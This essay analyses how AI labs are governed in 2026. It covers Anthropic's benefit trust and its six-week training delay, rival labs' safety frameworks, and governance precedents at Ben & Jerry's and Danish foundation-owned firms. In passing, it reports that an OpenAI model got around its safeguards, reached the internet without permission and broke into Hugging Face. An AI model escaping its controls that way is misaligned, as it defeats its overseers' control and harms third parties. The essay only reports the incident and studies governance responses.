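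The essay was written when the trust elected only some of the board, and parts of its case are now weaker. The trust now has the right to elect a majority, and outside investors can't outvote the founders to take that right away. But the complaint about secrecy still applied in October 2026. Besides the trust agreement, loops wanted Anthropic to publish a voting agreement to which the trust appears to be a party, because it might bind the trust to elect directors in a particular way. The trust's right to elect four directors would give it much less power if the agreement dictates some of its choices.

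The trust is not publicly known to have used its votes to decide a safety matter. It has elected directors, advised the company and written a commentary for Anthropic's 2026 public benefit report, but it isn't known to have removed a director or forced a delay. When Anthropic postponed training its next model in late 2026, the chief executive announced the decision, and there is no public sign that the trustees required the delay.

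This record is consistent with a powerless trust, but also with one that works as Anthropic intended, where directors take safety seriously because of who elects them. The long vacancy is better evidence for the sceptics. Trustees who saw the trust's majority as essential would probably have filled Kreps's seat faster, particularly in the months before a listing that gave the founders a permanent majority of the general vote.

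### The case for a guardian that can be removed

The ability to remove the trust could also be a strength. In 2023 Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said it was "not yet ready to hold this out as an example to emulate". Trustees who elect one another can become careless, or drift into a view of the mission that hardly anybody else shares. They have no voters or owners to correct them, and their mistakes could ruin a company worth more than a trillion dollars. There must be some way to replace such a body, and people would be foolish to invest in or work for a company without one.

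OpenAI's experience supports this argument, because its nonprofit's directors lost the 2023 dispute even though nobody could legally remove them. Anthropic employees who object to the trust's decisions have a formal vote, so they have an alternative to threatening to resign. The trustees would also have time to explain their decisions before the staff voted, whereas OpenAI's directors largely failed to explain theirs.

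The argument is less convincing about who should have the power of removal. The trust exists partly to check Anthropic's leaders, yet those leaders and their staff can apparently overrule it. They may all be committed to safety, but they will also have built the model in dispute, and most will own stock that loses value if the model is delayed. A better rule would also require the consent of someone with neither interest, such as a court or an outside body that the trustees and founders had agreed on in advance.

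Investors do not seem to need a power of removal. They bought about $81 billion of stock in the public offering after Anthropic told them they would have almost no influence over the company. They may have trusted the founders to restrain the trust if it became too cautious, using the same override that worries the trust's critics.

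## Delaying a model while rivals continue

On November 30, 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had postponed training its next model. He also asked lawmakers to slow down the whole industry. Anthropic's competitors had not agreed to wait, so the delay bears on how much a mission guardian can achieve when it controls only one company.

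### What Anthropic held back

Amodei described several measures, and some news reports conflated them. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) treated the six weeks as a delay to a model's release. But *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei applies the six weeks to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. The pause in releases is a separate decision.

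| Measure | What Anthropic holds back | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Training delay | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve |
| Limited internal use | Full use of one frontier model by its own staff | While it tested the model and strengthened its controls |
| Waiting period | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days after training |

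Amodei wrote that Anthropic's misuse classifiers, filters that check for dangerous uses such as cyberattacks, were not yet good enough for more capable models. The training delay is mainly meant to give the company time to improve its models' alignment and better protect their weights, the numbers a model learns in training, from theft. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic could extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

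According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, the company had also moved dozens of technical staff from building models to working on alignment, security and monitoring. More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were following them.

The 14-day wait is the narrowest of the measures. Anthropic calls it an experiment and can keep using its older models for research during the wait. Anthropic presumably also decides itself which new models advance the frontier and so have to wait.

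Outsiders can't easily tell how much the training delay changed, because they don't know Anthropic's original schedule. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that moving so many researchers off capabilities work was a loss in itself. That is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic gave up nothing, but it doesn't settle whether the six weeks were a real sacrifice. Anthropic's employees are best placed to find out, along with the outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture who, CyberScoop reports, now work inside the company with "employee-like access" to its models.

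### Who made the decision

Amodei wrote that "we recently decided" to require a higher standard of alignment and security. No public evidence indicates that Anthropic's board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust ordered the delay or had to approve it.

Management probably didn't need their permission. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company assesses and responds to dangerous capabilities. The policy leaves the final judgement on risk assessments, and on the resulting plans to develop or deploy a model, to the chief executive and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*). Before each release, an internal team studies whether the model could help cyberattackers, and Anthropic then decides case by case whether to delay, restrict or withhold it. The board's safety and risk committee helps oversee this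 work.

Amodei was also well protected from investors, since the founders and the trust together choose every director. The delay, like OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, is therefore evidence about the company's managers and provides little evidence about the guardian above them. The trust may have influenced Amodei indirectly, as Anthropic's 2023 design intended, but he had other reasons to act. Several well-known safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in the preceding months, according to Nolan. Shortly before the listing, a coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and on the day trading began more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters.

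Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when trading opened after the announcement. This is only weak evidence that a listed company can slow down without hurting its share price. Some buyers may have been reacting to weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption. Others may have concluded that a company willing to wait six weeks must be comfortably ahead.

A longer delay would be a harder test. Sharma suggests that before a board approves any launch, it should ask the chief financial officer to model a 90-day delay, including continuing computing bills, promises to customers and the effect on staff pay. If a pause would cause a financial crisis, the power to order one is of little use. Anthropic is better placed than most companies to withstand a delay, since by Mowshowitz's count it had about $131 billion on hand in October, before the public offering.

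### What Anthropic told investors in October

Anthropic's stock market filing, made five weeks before the essay, had given Mowshowitz a rather different impression. He concluded that Anthropic would not slow frontier development on its own. It would accept outside evaluators, but would adopt the rest of Amodei's proposals only if they applied across the industry. He saw "closing the loop", or using AI models to build better ones, as the core of the business plan, and reported that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. He thought the filing played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

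The two documents conflict less than they appear to. The filing concerned a general slowdown in AI progress, whereas in November Anthropic postponed one training run because it judged its own safeguards inadequate. On the filing's cover, Anthropic had also stated its balancing duty as a public benefit corporation. But the timing is awkward, because the delay began in the month the company sold its shares, and Amodei said only that the decision was made "recently". Buyers would presumably have wanted to know about the delay, although they have little cause for complaint because the share price rose.

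Amodei proposes a law requiring every company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which suggests how long it thinks it can delay if its rivals don't.

Anthropic's policy once committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Version 3.0, adopted on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. The new version included nonbinding goals and regular risk reports, and recast some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead".

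Anthropic replaced its old promise with what the newsletter Memorandum calls a "dual condition", under which it would consider a pause only if it led the field and the risk of catastrophe was material. A company that is behind would never have to stop under this rule, however dangerous its model, on the theory that stopping would only change who led the race. Memorandum calls this reasoning coherent but adds that every participant in every arms race has used it.

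Later in 2026 Anthropic began to argue for slowing down together. In June, soon after raising $65 billion, it said the world would benefit from being able to slow or briefly halt work on the most advanced models (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*). In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly and that commercial incentives could make the risks worse. The November measures partly return to acting alone, but they don't restore a promise that anyone could hold the company to.

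### Why six weeks may buy only two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated how the measures would affect when dangerous capabilities arrive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, puts the median effect of the training delay at only two to three days, though he thinks the group's model slightly underestimates it.

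The figure is so small because research and development continue during the delay. Anthropic's researchers can spend the six weeks improving their methods with the models they already have. Pretraining will benefit from those improvements when it starts in January, so the company recovers much of the lost time. Its main loss is that the new model arrives later and can't help with research in the meantime.

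The group expects the 14-day wait, which looks trivial by comparison, to matter more if Anthropic keeps it up, because it would apply to each new model and keep that model out of the research that produces the next one. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate when superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would arrive.

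| Measure | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities 2–3 days later | Not modelled |
| 14-day wait for each new model | AI research fully automated about 2 weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later | Superintelligence 37 days later |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | AI research about 2 months later, and white-collar work about 3.5–5 months later | Superintelligence 126 days later (60-day wait) |

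Even repeated waits add up slowly because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one they are waiting for. They point out that none of these measures comes close to the "extra year or two" Amodei had hoped for.

The estimates are very uncertain, as Lifland acknowledges, and the two sets are not independent because both come from the same model. They also depend on the assumption that AI will soon do much of the work of improving itself. If progress depends more on building data centres or on slow experiments, waiting periods would probably set a lab back even less, whereas delaying a large training run might set it back more.

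The two-to-three-day estimate is a strong reason not to describe the delay as a meaningful slowdown of AI, but a much weaker reason to call it useless. Anthropic said it postponed the run mainly to improve security and alignment, and six weeks of that work could be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who had already criticised Amodei's September essay, was scathing about the 14-day waiting period. He had compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needed to stop. After reading the new essay, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 85 would have been a more accurate figure than 50. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement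 from a dangerous level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would total only 84 days.

### Clauses that respond to a careless rival

Developers' own safety frameworks also account for competition. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, updated in April 2025, says the company "may adjust" its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

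OpenAI's leaders can invoke this clause on the advice of the company's internal Safety Advisory Group. The Safety and Security Committee could still refuse by using its power to require safeguards beyond the framework's.

In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, warned that its adoption of the safeguards may depend on whether organizations "across the field adopt similar protocols". Councils inside Google review these decisions, and no outside body has to agree. Meta's framework of the same month had a similar effect because it counted only models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. This excluded a model that offered only the help already available from a competitor.

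Of the four, only Anthropic gives a mission guardian an explicit role. Sharma reports that both the board and the trust must approve the risk report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' systems pose much of the risk anyway. This gives the trust real power in a case where a company would be tempted to lower its standards. But the trust has no say when management calls a model safe on its own merits, and the executives who write the report have considerable influence over which argument it relies on.

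Few outsiders could sue if management skipped the approval. Anthropic published the trust agreement with its October filing. Sharma found that outside shareholders can enforce it only if they have held at least 10 percent of the relevant votes for a year and keep that stake throughout the lawsuit. At Anthropic's size, such a stake would be worth tens of billions of dollars. The trustees, the company and the founders' jointly owned company have their own rights to enforce the agreement.

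The reasoning behind these clauses is sound for some kinds of misuse. If anyone can already get detailed help with a cyberattack from one company's model, a second company that blocks the same help protects few people and annoys its legitimate customers. The reasoning is much less convincing for loss of control, because a second uncontrolled model adds to the danger even if a rival has already lost control of its own.

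Standards could also fall together. OpenAI has promised to stay more protective than the careless rival, so it cannot match that rival exactly. But if several companies each stay only slightly above the least careful developer, that developer in effect sets the standard for all of them.

### Developers without a mission guardian

Google bought DeepMind, then a London start-up, in 2014, and DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that one of their ideas was a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks that spring. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, told staff that an ethics board would review the laboratory's work, but senior Google executives were to hold most of its seats.

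Google had no need to give DeepMind's founders what they were asking for. They had already sold it the company by the time they were negotiating, and it was paying for the laboratory's heavy losses. By contrast, OpenAI's charity was there before the investors, who had to accept it, and Anthropic's founders could write the trust into their fundraising terms. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, which tied the laboratory more closely to Google's products.

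The board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, now has ultimate oversight of Google DeepMind. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of Alphabet's votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta. This control lets the founders ignore impatient investors, so either company could choose an expensive delay. But nobody could require one on the mission's behalf, and the founders own enough stock that the cost would matter to them.

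Elon Musk's xAI had a public mission in its legal form but gave nobody but Musk the power to protect it. He set it up in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's equivalent of a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had given up that status by May 2024, when Musk was pursuing his first lawsuit against OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its mission. He later withdrew the suit. In February 2026 xAI became part of his rocket company, SpaceX, whose directors now oversee AI as well as rockets and satellites.

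Dropping benefit corporation status probably made little difference to any safety decision at xAI, because a benefit corporation's duties are weak and Musk controlled the company before and after. But it shows how easily a company can drop that status if the people who control it want to. No charity owned xAI, so no attorney general had the authority over its change of form that two attorneys general had over OpenAI's restructuring.

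Two central witnesses to OpenAI's 2023 crisis chose not to have an independent overseer when they founded their own companies. Ilya Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The company planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, and said this business model would keep safety "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab is a public benefit corporation, but The Information reported in 2025 that her vote on its board outweighs those of all the other directors combined. Neither founder is likely to be fired by the board, as Sam Altman was in 2023, so their companies depend on the founders' own judgement.

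### The argument from competition

Even if the trustees of Anthropic's trust learned of every danger in time and always got their way, they would control only Anthropic. If the company stopped and its rivals continued, a rival would build the same capabilities somewhat later, perhaps with weaker safeguards. Anthropic would meanwhile lose revenue, staff and some of its influence over the industry.

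This is a serious worry because the leads between companies are short. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of these companies described the same problem in *Pacing the Frontier*, writing that every company and country was under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

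A commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued against a careful company stopping alone. If the company thinks AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if that company leads, but only 60 percent if somebody else does, then by its own estimates stopping lowers the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points.

Trustees with no money at stake face this problem too. Even if they care only about humanity, they could sincerely conclude that humanity is better off if their company keeps going, and no arrangement of votes and stock can prevent that.

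But the example's conclusion depends almost entirely on the 20-point gap. If a rival's chance of doing well were 78 percent, the company would lose only two points by stopping, and it could easily make those up if the pause improved its safeguards. Developers are also poor judges of the gap, because each has strong reasons to believe that it is the careful one. The example also compares leading with stopping altogether, but a company that is three months ahead can wait six weeks and still be ahead.

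### What a delay can achieve alone

A model can do harm before anyone else has built its equal, as OpenAI's did when it broke into Hugging Face. A company that holds such a model back prevents that harm whatever its rivals do. Better protection for a model's weights has the same benefit, and it also makes the company's competitive position safer, because a lead is worth little if another company or government can steal the model. The argument from competition does not apply to this kind of risk, so a guardian's power to stop its own company is valuable.

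Amodei makes the larger claim that a careful leader changes how its competitors behave, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies then take more interest in the practice. He adds that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

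The mechanism is plausible, because AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. But the evidence for it is mostly Amodei's own account, and he has an interest in believing it. His best recent example is Anthropic's September commitment to embedded evaluators, after which a White House accord on superintelligence recommended similar steps across the industry. The order of events fits his theory but doesn't prove that Anthropic's example led to the recommendation.

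Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a leading company prompts others to copy its safety practices but also to hurry to catch up with its models. He thinks this is a poor exchange because he considers even Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field and that a company can set an example, though less powerfully, without being first. That concession weakens the case against delay, because a company that slipped to second place would keep some of its influence.

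OpenAI's conduct somewhat supports the idea of a norm. It delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and Greg Brockman published their own, proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Two leading competitors thus postponed training within about three months of each other, and both acknowledged that slowing down would hurt them. But OpenAI acted first, in response to a failure, so it was not following Anthropic's example. Neither company invoked OpenAI's old promise to stop and assist a safer rival.

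### Whether delay leads to common rules

If no company wants to slow down alone, the obvious remedy is a rule that applies to all of them. Amodei wants American law to require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and to limit how quickly companies can use new models to build their successors. CyberScoop reports that he considered two ways for the government to slow the whole field. It could cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, or block the training and release of new models until safeguards catch up. He prefers the second because it rewards companies for making their technology safer.

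Lifland prefers caps on computing power, partly because risk assessment is too immature to avoid contested judgements about which models are safe enough. His larger disagreement is about time, because he thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the United States could slow down alone without losing its lead over China. He therefore wants an early pause, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiations for an international agreement. Amodei opposes a general pause because he thinks it would let authoritarian states build advanced AI first, though he too supports working with China on safety.

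A company that has already delayed a model is more believable when it asks for such rules, because it has shown that the request is more than a way to hold back competitors. It would also gain from a law that made them bear the same costs. But a voluntary delay can give legislators an excuse to let the industry regulate itself. No law had resulted from Anthropic's delay by early December, though Congress had barely had time to respond.

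The evidence so far suggests that control over one developer can keep that developer's own dangerous models out of use. On the best available estimate, it can hardly change when such models first appear unless other companies or governments join in. A guardian that cares about that timing would need to consider what its company asks of lawmakers as well as what it releases. But OpenAI's mission-only rule does not expressly cover lobbying, and Anthropic's trust has no known power over the company's positions on legislation beyond its choice of directors.

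## Mission control in companies outside AI

OpenAI and Anthropic are too new to show how a mission guardian behaves over decades, but companies in other industries have had similar arrangements for longer. The closest precedent is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors shared power with its owner, Unilever, for two decades before the two sides fell out over sales in Israel. Foundations in northern Europe have controlled large companies for generations, usually with good commercial results.

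### The sale to Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and said the business was about both profits and people, which they called the "double dip". By 1999 its share price had fallen nearly 50 percent from its peak, and in 2000 Unilever, a large consumer goods group, bought the company. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, describe the unusual terms Unilever accepted to get the deal.

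Unilever appointed the chief executive, who ran the company's operations and finances. A separate board of eleven was primarily responsible for the social mission and the "essential integrity" of the brand. Unilever filled two of the board's seats. The other nine directors elected one another, and only a majority of the nine could remove one of them. They could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in a way they reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's integrity, but they had no control over the budget, the staff or the company's website.

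The two sides kept their disagreements private for about twenty years. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont. The independent directors objected that this would devastate the local economy, and according to a lawsuit the board later brought, Unilever dropped the plan. That account may be biased in the directors' favor, but if it is accurate, they imposed a real cost on Unilever for the sake of the mission, without a public fight.

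### The dispute over Israel

Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's under licence since the late 1980s, including in territory beyond Israel's 1967 borders. Activists began pressing Ben & Jerry's board to end those sales around 2014. Anuradha Mittal, who ran a nonprofit that was also active on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, became the board's chair in 2018. In 2020 the board told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements. Zinger could not stop selling only there, because Israeli law forbids a company that serves the rest of the country to refuse customers because of where they live.

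On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The Unilever-appointed chief executive added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The independent directors had not agreed to this promise and publicly disowned it.

More than 30 American states had laws against doing business with companies that boycott Israel, and at least half a dozen of them ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund held $111 million of Unilever stock. Zinger sued Unilever and Ben & Jerry's, other plaintiffs brought two class actions in Israel, and the Israeli competition authority opened an investigation. Nelson Peltz, an activist investor whose fund was buying shares in the company, advised Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, to end the boycott. Peltz joined Unilever's board in July 2022, and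 Jope announced his retirement two months later.

Unilever had by then overridden the independent directors. In June 2022 it settled with Zinger, giving him what he needed to run the business in Israel and the disputed territory indefinitely, including the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand. The directors' decision therefore led to Zinger, who had been a licensee with eighteen months of business left, becoming an owner.

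The independent directors sued Unilever, which settled that December. Unilever agreed to pay $5 million over two years to human rights groups that Mittal would choose, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent, and to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers. Unilever then rejected Mittal's first choices, and an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. The board sued again in November 2024.

Unilever had already decided to leave the ice cream business. In December 2025 it finished spinning off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum imposed a retroactive nine-year limit on the independent directors' terms, which forced out Mittal and two colleagues. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the owner's two appointees on the board. Magnum said it would appoint a new independent chair, who would choose new directors.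 In early 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

### The case against guardians nobody can remove

Fried and Reiter agree with the usual criticism that mission guardians may give way to investors, but argue that guardians can also do too much. An ordinary company can measure profit, pay directors for producing it and replace those who don't. Nobody can measure benefit to humanity well enough to pay or replace guardians on that basis. If investors also cannot remove the guardians, the guardians are "agents without principals" who answer only to themselves.

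Such an arrangement has not necessarily failed if it harms investors, since they may have agreed to bear some cost for the mission. Fried and Reiter consider it a failure only when the guardians harm investors and also defeat their own mission, which they call "double trouble". At Ben & Jerry's, the directors tried to end sales and instead made them permanent. Fried and Reiter interpret OpenAI's 2023 dismissal of Sam Altman the same way, because it endangered the investors' money and ended with Altman back in charge.

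Anthropic is the only other company Fried and Reiter know of with investors and guardians whose aims conflict so sharply. They think it may have avoided a similar crisis because a supermajority of its investors could remove the trust. Founders and employees now appear to hold that power instead. Fried and Reiter recommend that companies with guardians adopt a "kill switch" of this kind, and they predict that few will choose guardians without one. Fried told Gioino that somebody might copy Anthropic's structure if it works for 10 or 15 years.

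They do not argue for abolishing OpenAI's nonprofit control, and they say they do not know whether society is better off with guardians that investors cannot remove. Like most critics, they expect OpenAI's directors to be tempted in the near term to put growth before the mission. They worry more about successors whom nobody can foresee, because an arrangement that works under one set of directors may fail under another twenty years later.

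Fried discloses that he has been an expert witness in a private arbitration related to a dispute the paper covers. This gives readers a reason to check his argument against the facts, and the paper includes enough facts for them to do so.

### How much three companies can prove

Two failures among three companies can show that a danger exists but not how common it is. The count also depends on how Fried and Reiter choose their cases. They include only companies whose missions were understood "from inception" to conflict sharply with investors' interests. They leave out Bosch and Patagonia, which have mission-driven owners but no outside investors, and companies such as Hershey, where a trust uses its dividends to support a school and so wants profits as investors do.

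Ben & Jerry's does not fit this description very well. Its founders believed that profit and social purpose could support each other, and the mission that Unilever accepted in 2000 covered matters such as sustainability, philanthropy and opposition to a growth hormone for cows. Fried and Reiter themselves write that nobody at the time would have imagined a fight over Israel. If a sharp conflict can develop later, some of the companies they exclude also belong in the comparison, and including them makes the record of guardians look less alarming.

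They also argue that the boycott fell outside the company's historical mission and breached its charter's requirement to be nonpartisan. If so, the directors replaced the mission with a cause of their own, which is a different problem from pursuing the agreed mission too hard. A clearer charter might prevent this, and at a charity such as the OpenAI Foundation, an attorney general could also challenge it.

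The financial damage is hard to measure. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of its roughly $150 billion market value in a very short period around the announcement, but they acknowledge that it published disappointing results at the same time. According to the headline of the news article they cite, the fall was due to rising commodity prices, which had reduced Unilever's expected profit margins.

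Gioino gives a larger figure, a loss of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. Her six-month window runs into January 2022, when investors also reacted badly to Unilever's failed bid for drug company GSK's consumer health business. A headline about Jope's retirement mentioned the GSK "debacle" and Peltz's arrival but not ice cream. By Gioino's count, the states divested almost $1 billion, less than 1 percent of Unilever's value, so those sales alone can't explain much of the fall. The boycott certainly led to lawsuits, took up management time and damaged goodwill, but nobody has shown that it cost shareholders tens of billions of dollars.

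The evidence that the directors defeated their own aim is stronger, because Zinger can now sell the ice cream indefinitely. But they did win some money for causes they supported, and Zinger did not receive the English-language trademarks. Fried and Reiter suggest that taking a stand may have mattered more to the directors than succeeding.

Unilever could not dismiss the directors who had made the decision, but it could reverse the decision because it still controlled the business. The case could therefore support giving guardians more power. The OpenAI Foundation must approve any sale of the company's material assets, so OpenAI's management could not sell a disputed business on its own, as Unilever did. Eldar and Orberg favour protecting companies with a social mission more strongly from investors, whereas a switch that lets investors remove the guardians does the opposite. The better remedy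 depends on whether guardians more often overreach or give in, and three companies are too few to show which is more common.

### Novo Nordisk's foundation uses its votes

Much more evidence exists on whether companies suffer when nobody can remove the people who control them. Hansmann and Thomsen (2018) report that foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest corporations. The boards of these foundations appoint their own members, whom nobody else can replace and whose pay does not depend on the company's profits. The two researchers find it striking that so many established and highly successful companies have such owners, since economists usually expect managers to perform badly without pressure from people who profit from the business.

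*The Governance of Foundation owned Firms* (2023) counts about 200 foundation-owned companies on stock markets worldwide. One of the best known is Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of insulin and obesity drugs. In November 2024 the Novo Nordisk Foundation held 28.05 percent of the company's capital and 77.28 percent of its votes through a holding company, according to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance*. Most of the foundation's holding is in shares that carry about ten times as many votes per unit of capital as the company's other shares.

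The foundation used those votes in 2025. Novo Nordisk had issued several profit warnings and abruptly replaced its chief executive, and its obesity drug sales were growing more slowly. Its shares had fallen 36 percent since the start of the year, according to BioSpace's *Novo Foundation replaces pharma's board, revealing deep divisions over leadership*. The board wanted to add a few directors with new skills while keeping some continuity, but the foundation wanted more extensive change. In October, Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that the board and the foundation could not agree and that the board had taken into account the foundation's majority of the votes.

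Seven directors, including the chair and vice chair, left at a shareholder meeting on November 14, and shareholders elected four new ones. The new chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, already chaired the foundation and had once been the company's chief executive. He said the company needed "a fresh set of eyes" to support management, and objected when an analyst called the intervention "a bit of a coup". He also said there was no disagreement about strategy under the new chief executive, who was cutting thousands of jobs.

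A foundation with little more than a quarter of the capital could thus replace most of the company's board within weeks. But it did so to improve a struggling business. The foundation exists partly to give the company a stable commercial base, and its grants for medical research and other causes depend on income from the company. Other investors may have disliked Sørensen's methods, but he was not asking them to give up profits. The episode shows that a foundation's votes can be effective, but not what happens when a foundation wants to stop a profitable product because of its dangers.

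Sørensen's two jobs also raised concerns about concentrated power, and BNN Bloomberg's *Novo Nordisk shareholders approve new board chair* (2025) described the arrangement as unprecedented in the company's history. In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, Hansmann and Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies performed better when the foundation's board kept some distance from management. They suggest that distance leads board members to view the company more as outside owners would. This is a reason to be wary of OpenAI's structure, in which most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. But the study measured economic performance, and a board trying to detect safety problems may benefit more from being close to the business.

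### Survival and time horizons

Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) made the most detailed comparison of how long foundation-owned companies last, in *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*. They followed 394 Danish foundation-owned companies from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with about 50,000 other limited liability companies, leaving out financial firms and very small ones. The foundation-owned companies averaged 817 employees, compared with 38 for companies in general, so the researchers also compared them separately with larger companies and with family businesses.

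| Measure | Foundation-owned | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of surviving beyond 40 years | 30 percent | 10 percent |
| Companies alive at age 30 that were still alive at 60 | 70 percent | 20 percent |
| Equity as a share of assets | 52 percent | 42 percent |
| Score for long-term behaviour, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

"Survival" here means that a company neither closed nor was absorbed by another, so a successful company that accepted a takeover could count as a failure. After adjusting for size, profitability and industry, the researchers found that foundation-owned companies were less likely to disappear than other companies, but not significantly less likely than family businesses. Managers also left foundation-owned companies less often, after adjusting for the number of managers at each company.

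The difference in time horizons is much smaller than the difference in survival. The long-term score combines nine measures of investment, employment and financing, such as research spending, job cuts and the length of a company's debts. After the adjustments, foundation ownership added only about 0.01 to the score. Among larger companies, foundation-owned ones scored lower on the investment part, although the data on research spending were poor. Foundation-owned companies appear to be more cautious with debt, but the study provides little evidence that they invest much more for the future.

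### Profits

Thomsen and colleagues did not test financial performance in that study. In *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance*, Thomsen (1996) examined the 300 largest Danish companies from 1982 to 1992 and found that foundation-owned companies did slightly better than those with private owners or widely spread shareholders. Thomsen and Schroeder (2026) found that foundation-owned companies in a worldwide sample of listed companies did at least as well as similar family- and investor-owned ones, measured by profit relative to assets and by Tobin's q, which compares a company's market value with the value of its assets.

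These profitable companies also pursued other goals. *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* (2025), by Schröder and Thomsen, compared listed companies of similar size in the same industries between 2003 and 2020. The foundation-owned ones had better environmental and social scores, and they kept up that work during the financial crisis. A foundation can evidently pursue some social aims without ruining its investors. But the companies could choose affordable improvements, which is easier than withdrawing their most profitable product.

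These findings are evidence against the idea that self-appointed controllers usually damage a company. They do not refute Fried and Reiter, who attribute the danger to unaccountable guardians combined with a mission that conflicts with profit. The Danish study contains little evidence about that combination, because Thomsen and colleagues excluded foundations whose business concerns were secondary to charitable or government-linked work. They might have excluded an organisation like the OpenAI Foundation for the same reason.

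### Why selection matters

Founders often choose foundation ownership late in life, when they have no suitable heir. A typical company might be 30 years old by then, so the many companies that failed earlier never become foundation-owned. This inflates the 40-year survival figures for foundation-owned companies. The comparison from age 30 to age 60 removes much of this bias, and a large gap in survival remains.

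The founder's judgement still affects the comparison, however, because a founder is more likely to create a foundation for a company that is stable, profitable and able to manage without outside owners. Such a company might have lasted just as long under family ownership. The researchers acknowledge that long-term thinking may lead to foundation ownership rather than result from it. To separate the two, they would need an event that pushed otherwise similar companies into different kinds of ownership.

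Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues added in a *Corrigendum* (2019) that nine industrial foundations, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation, had helped fund their project. This does not invalidate the results, and the researchers were open about the results' limits, but Thomsen was involved in most of the studies described here, so independent confirmation would be valuable. Even Thomsen (2026) calls the evidence on economic performance in corporate finance research "sparse".

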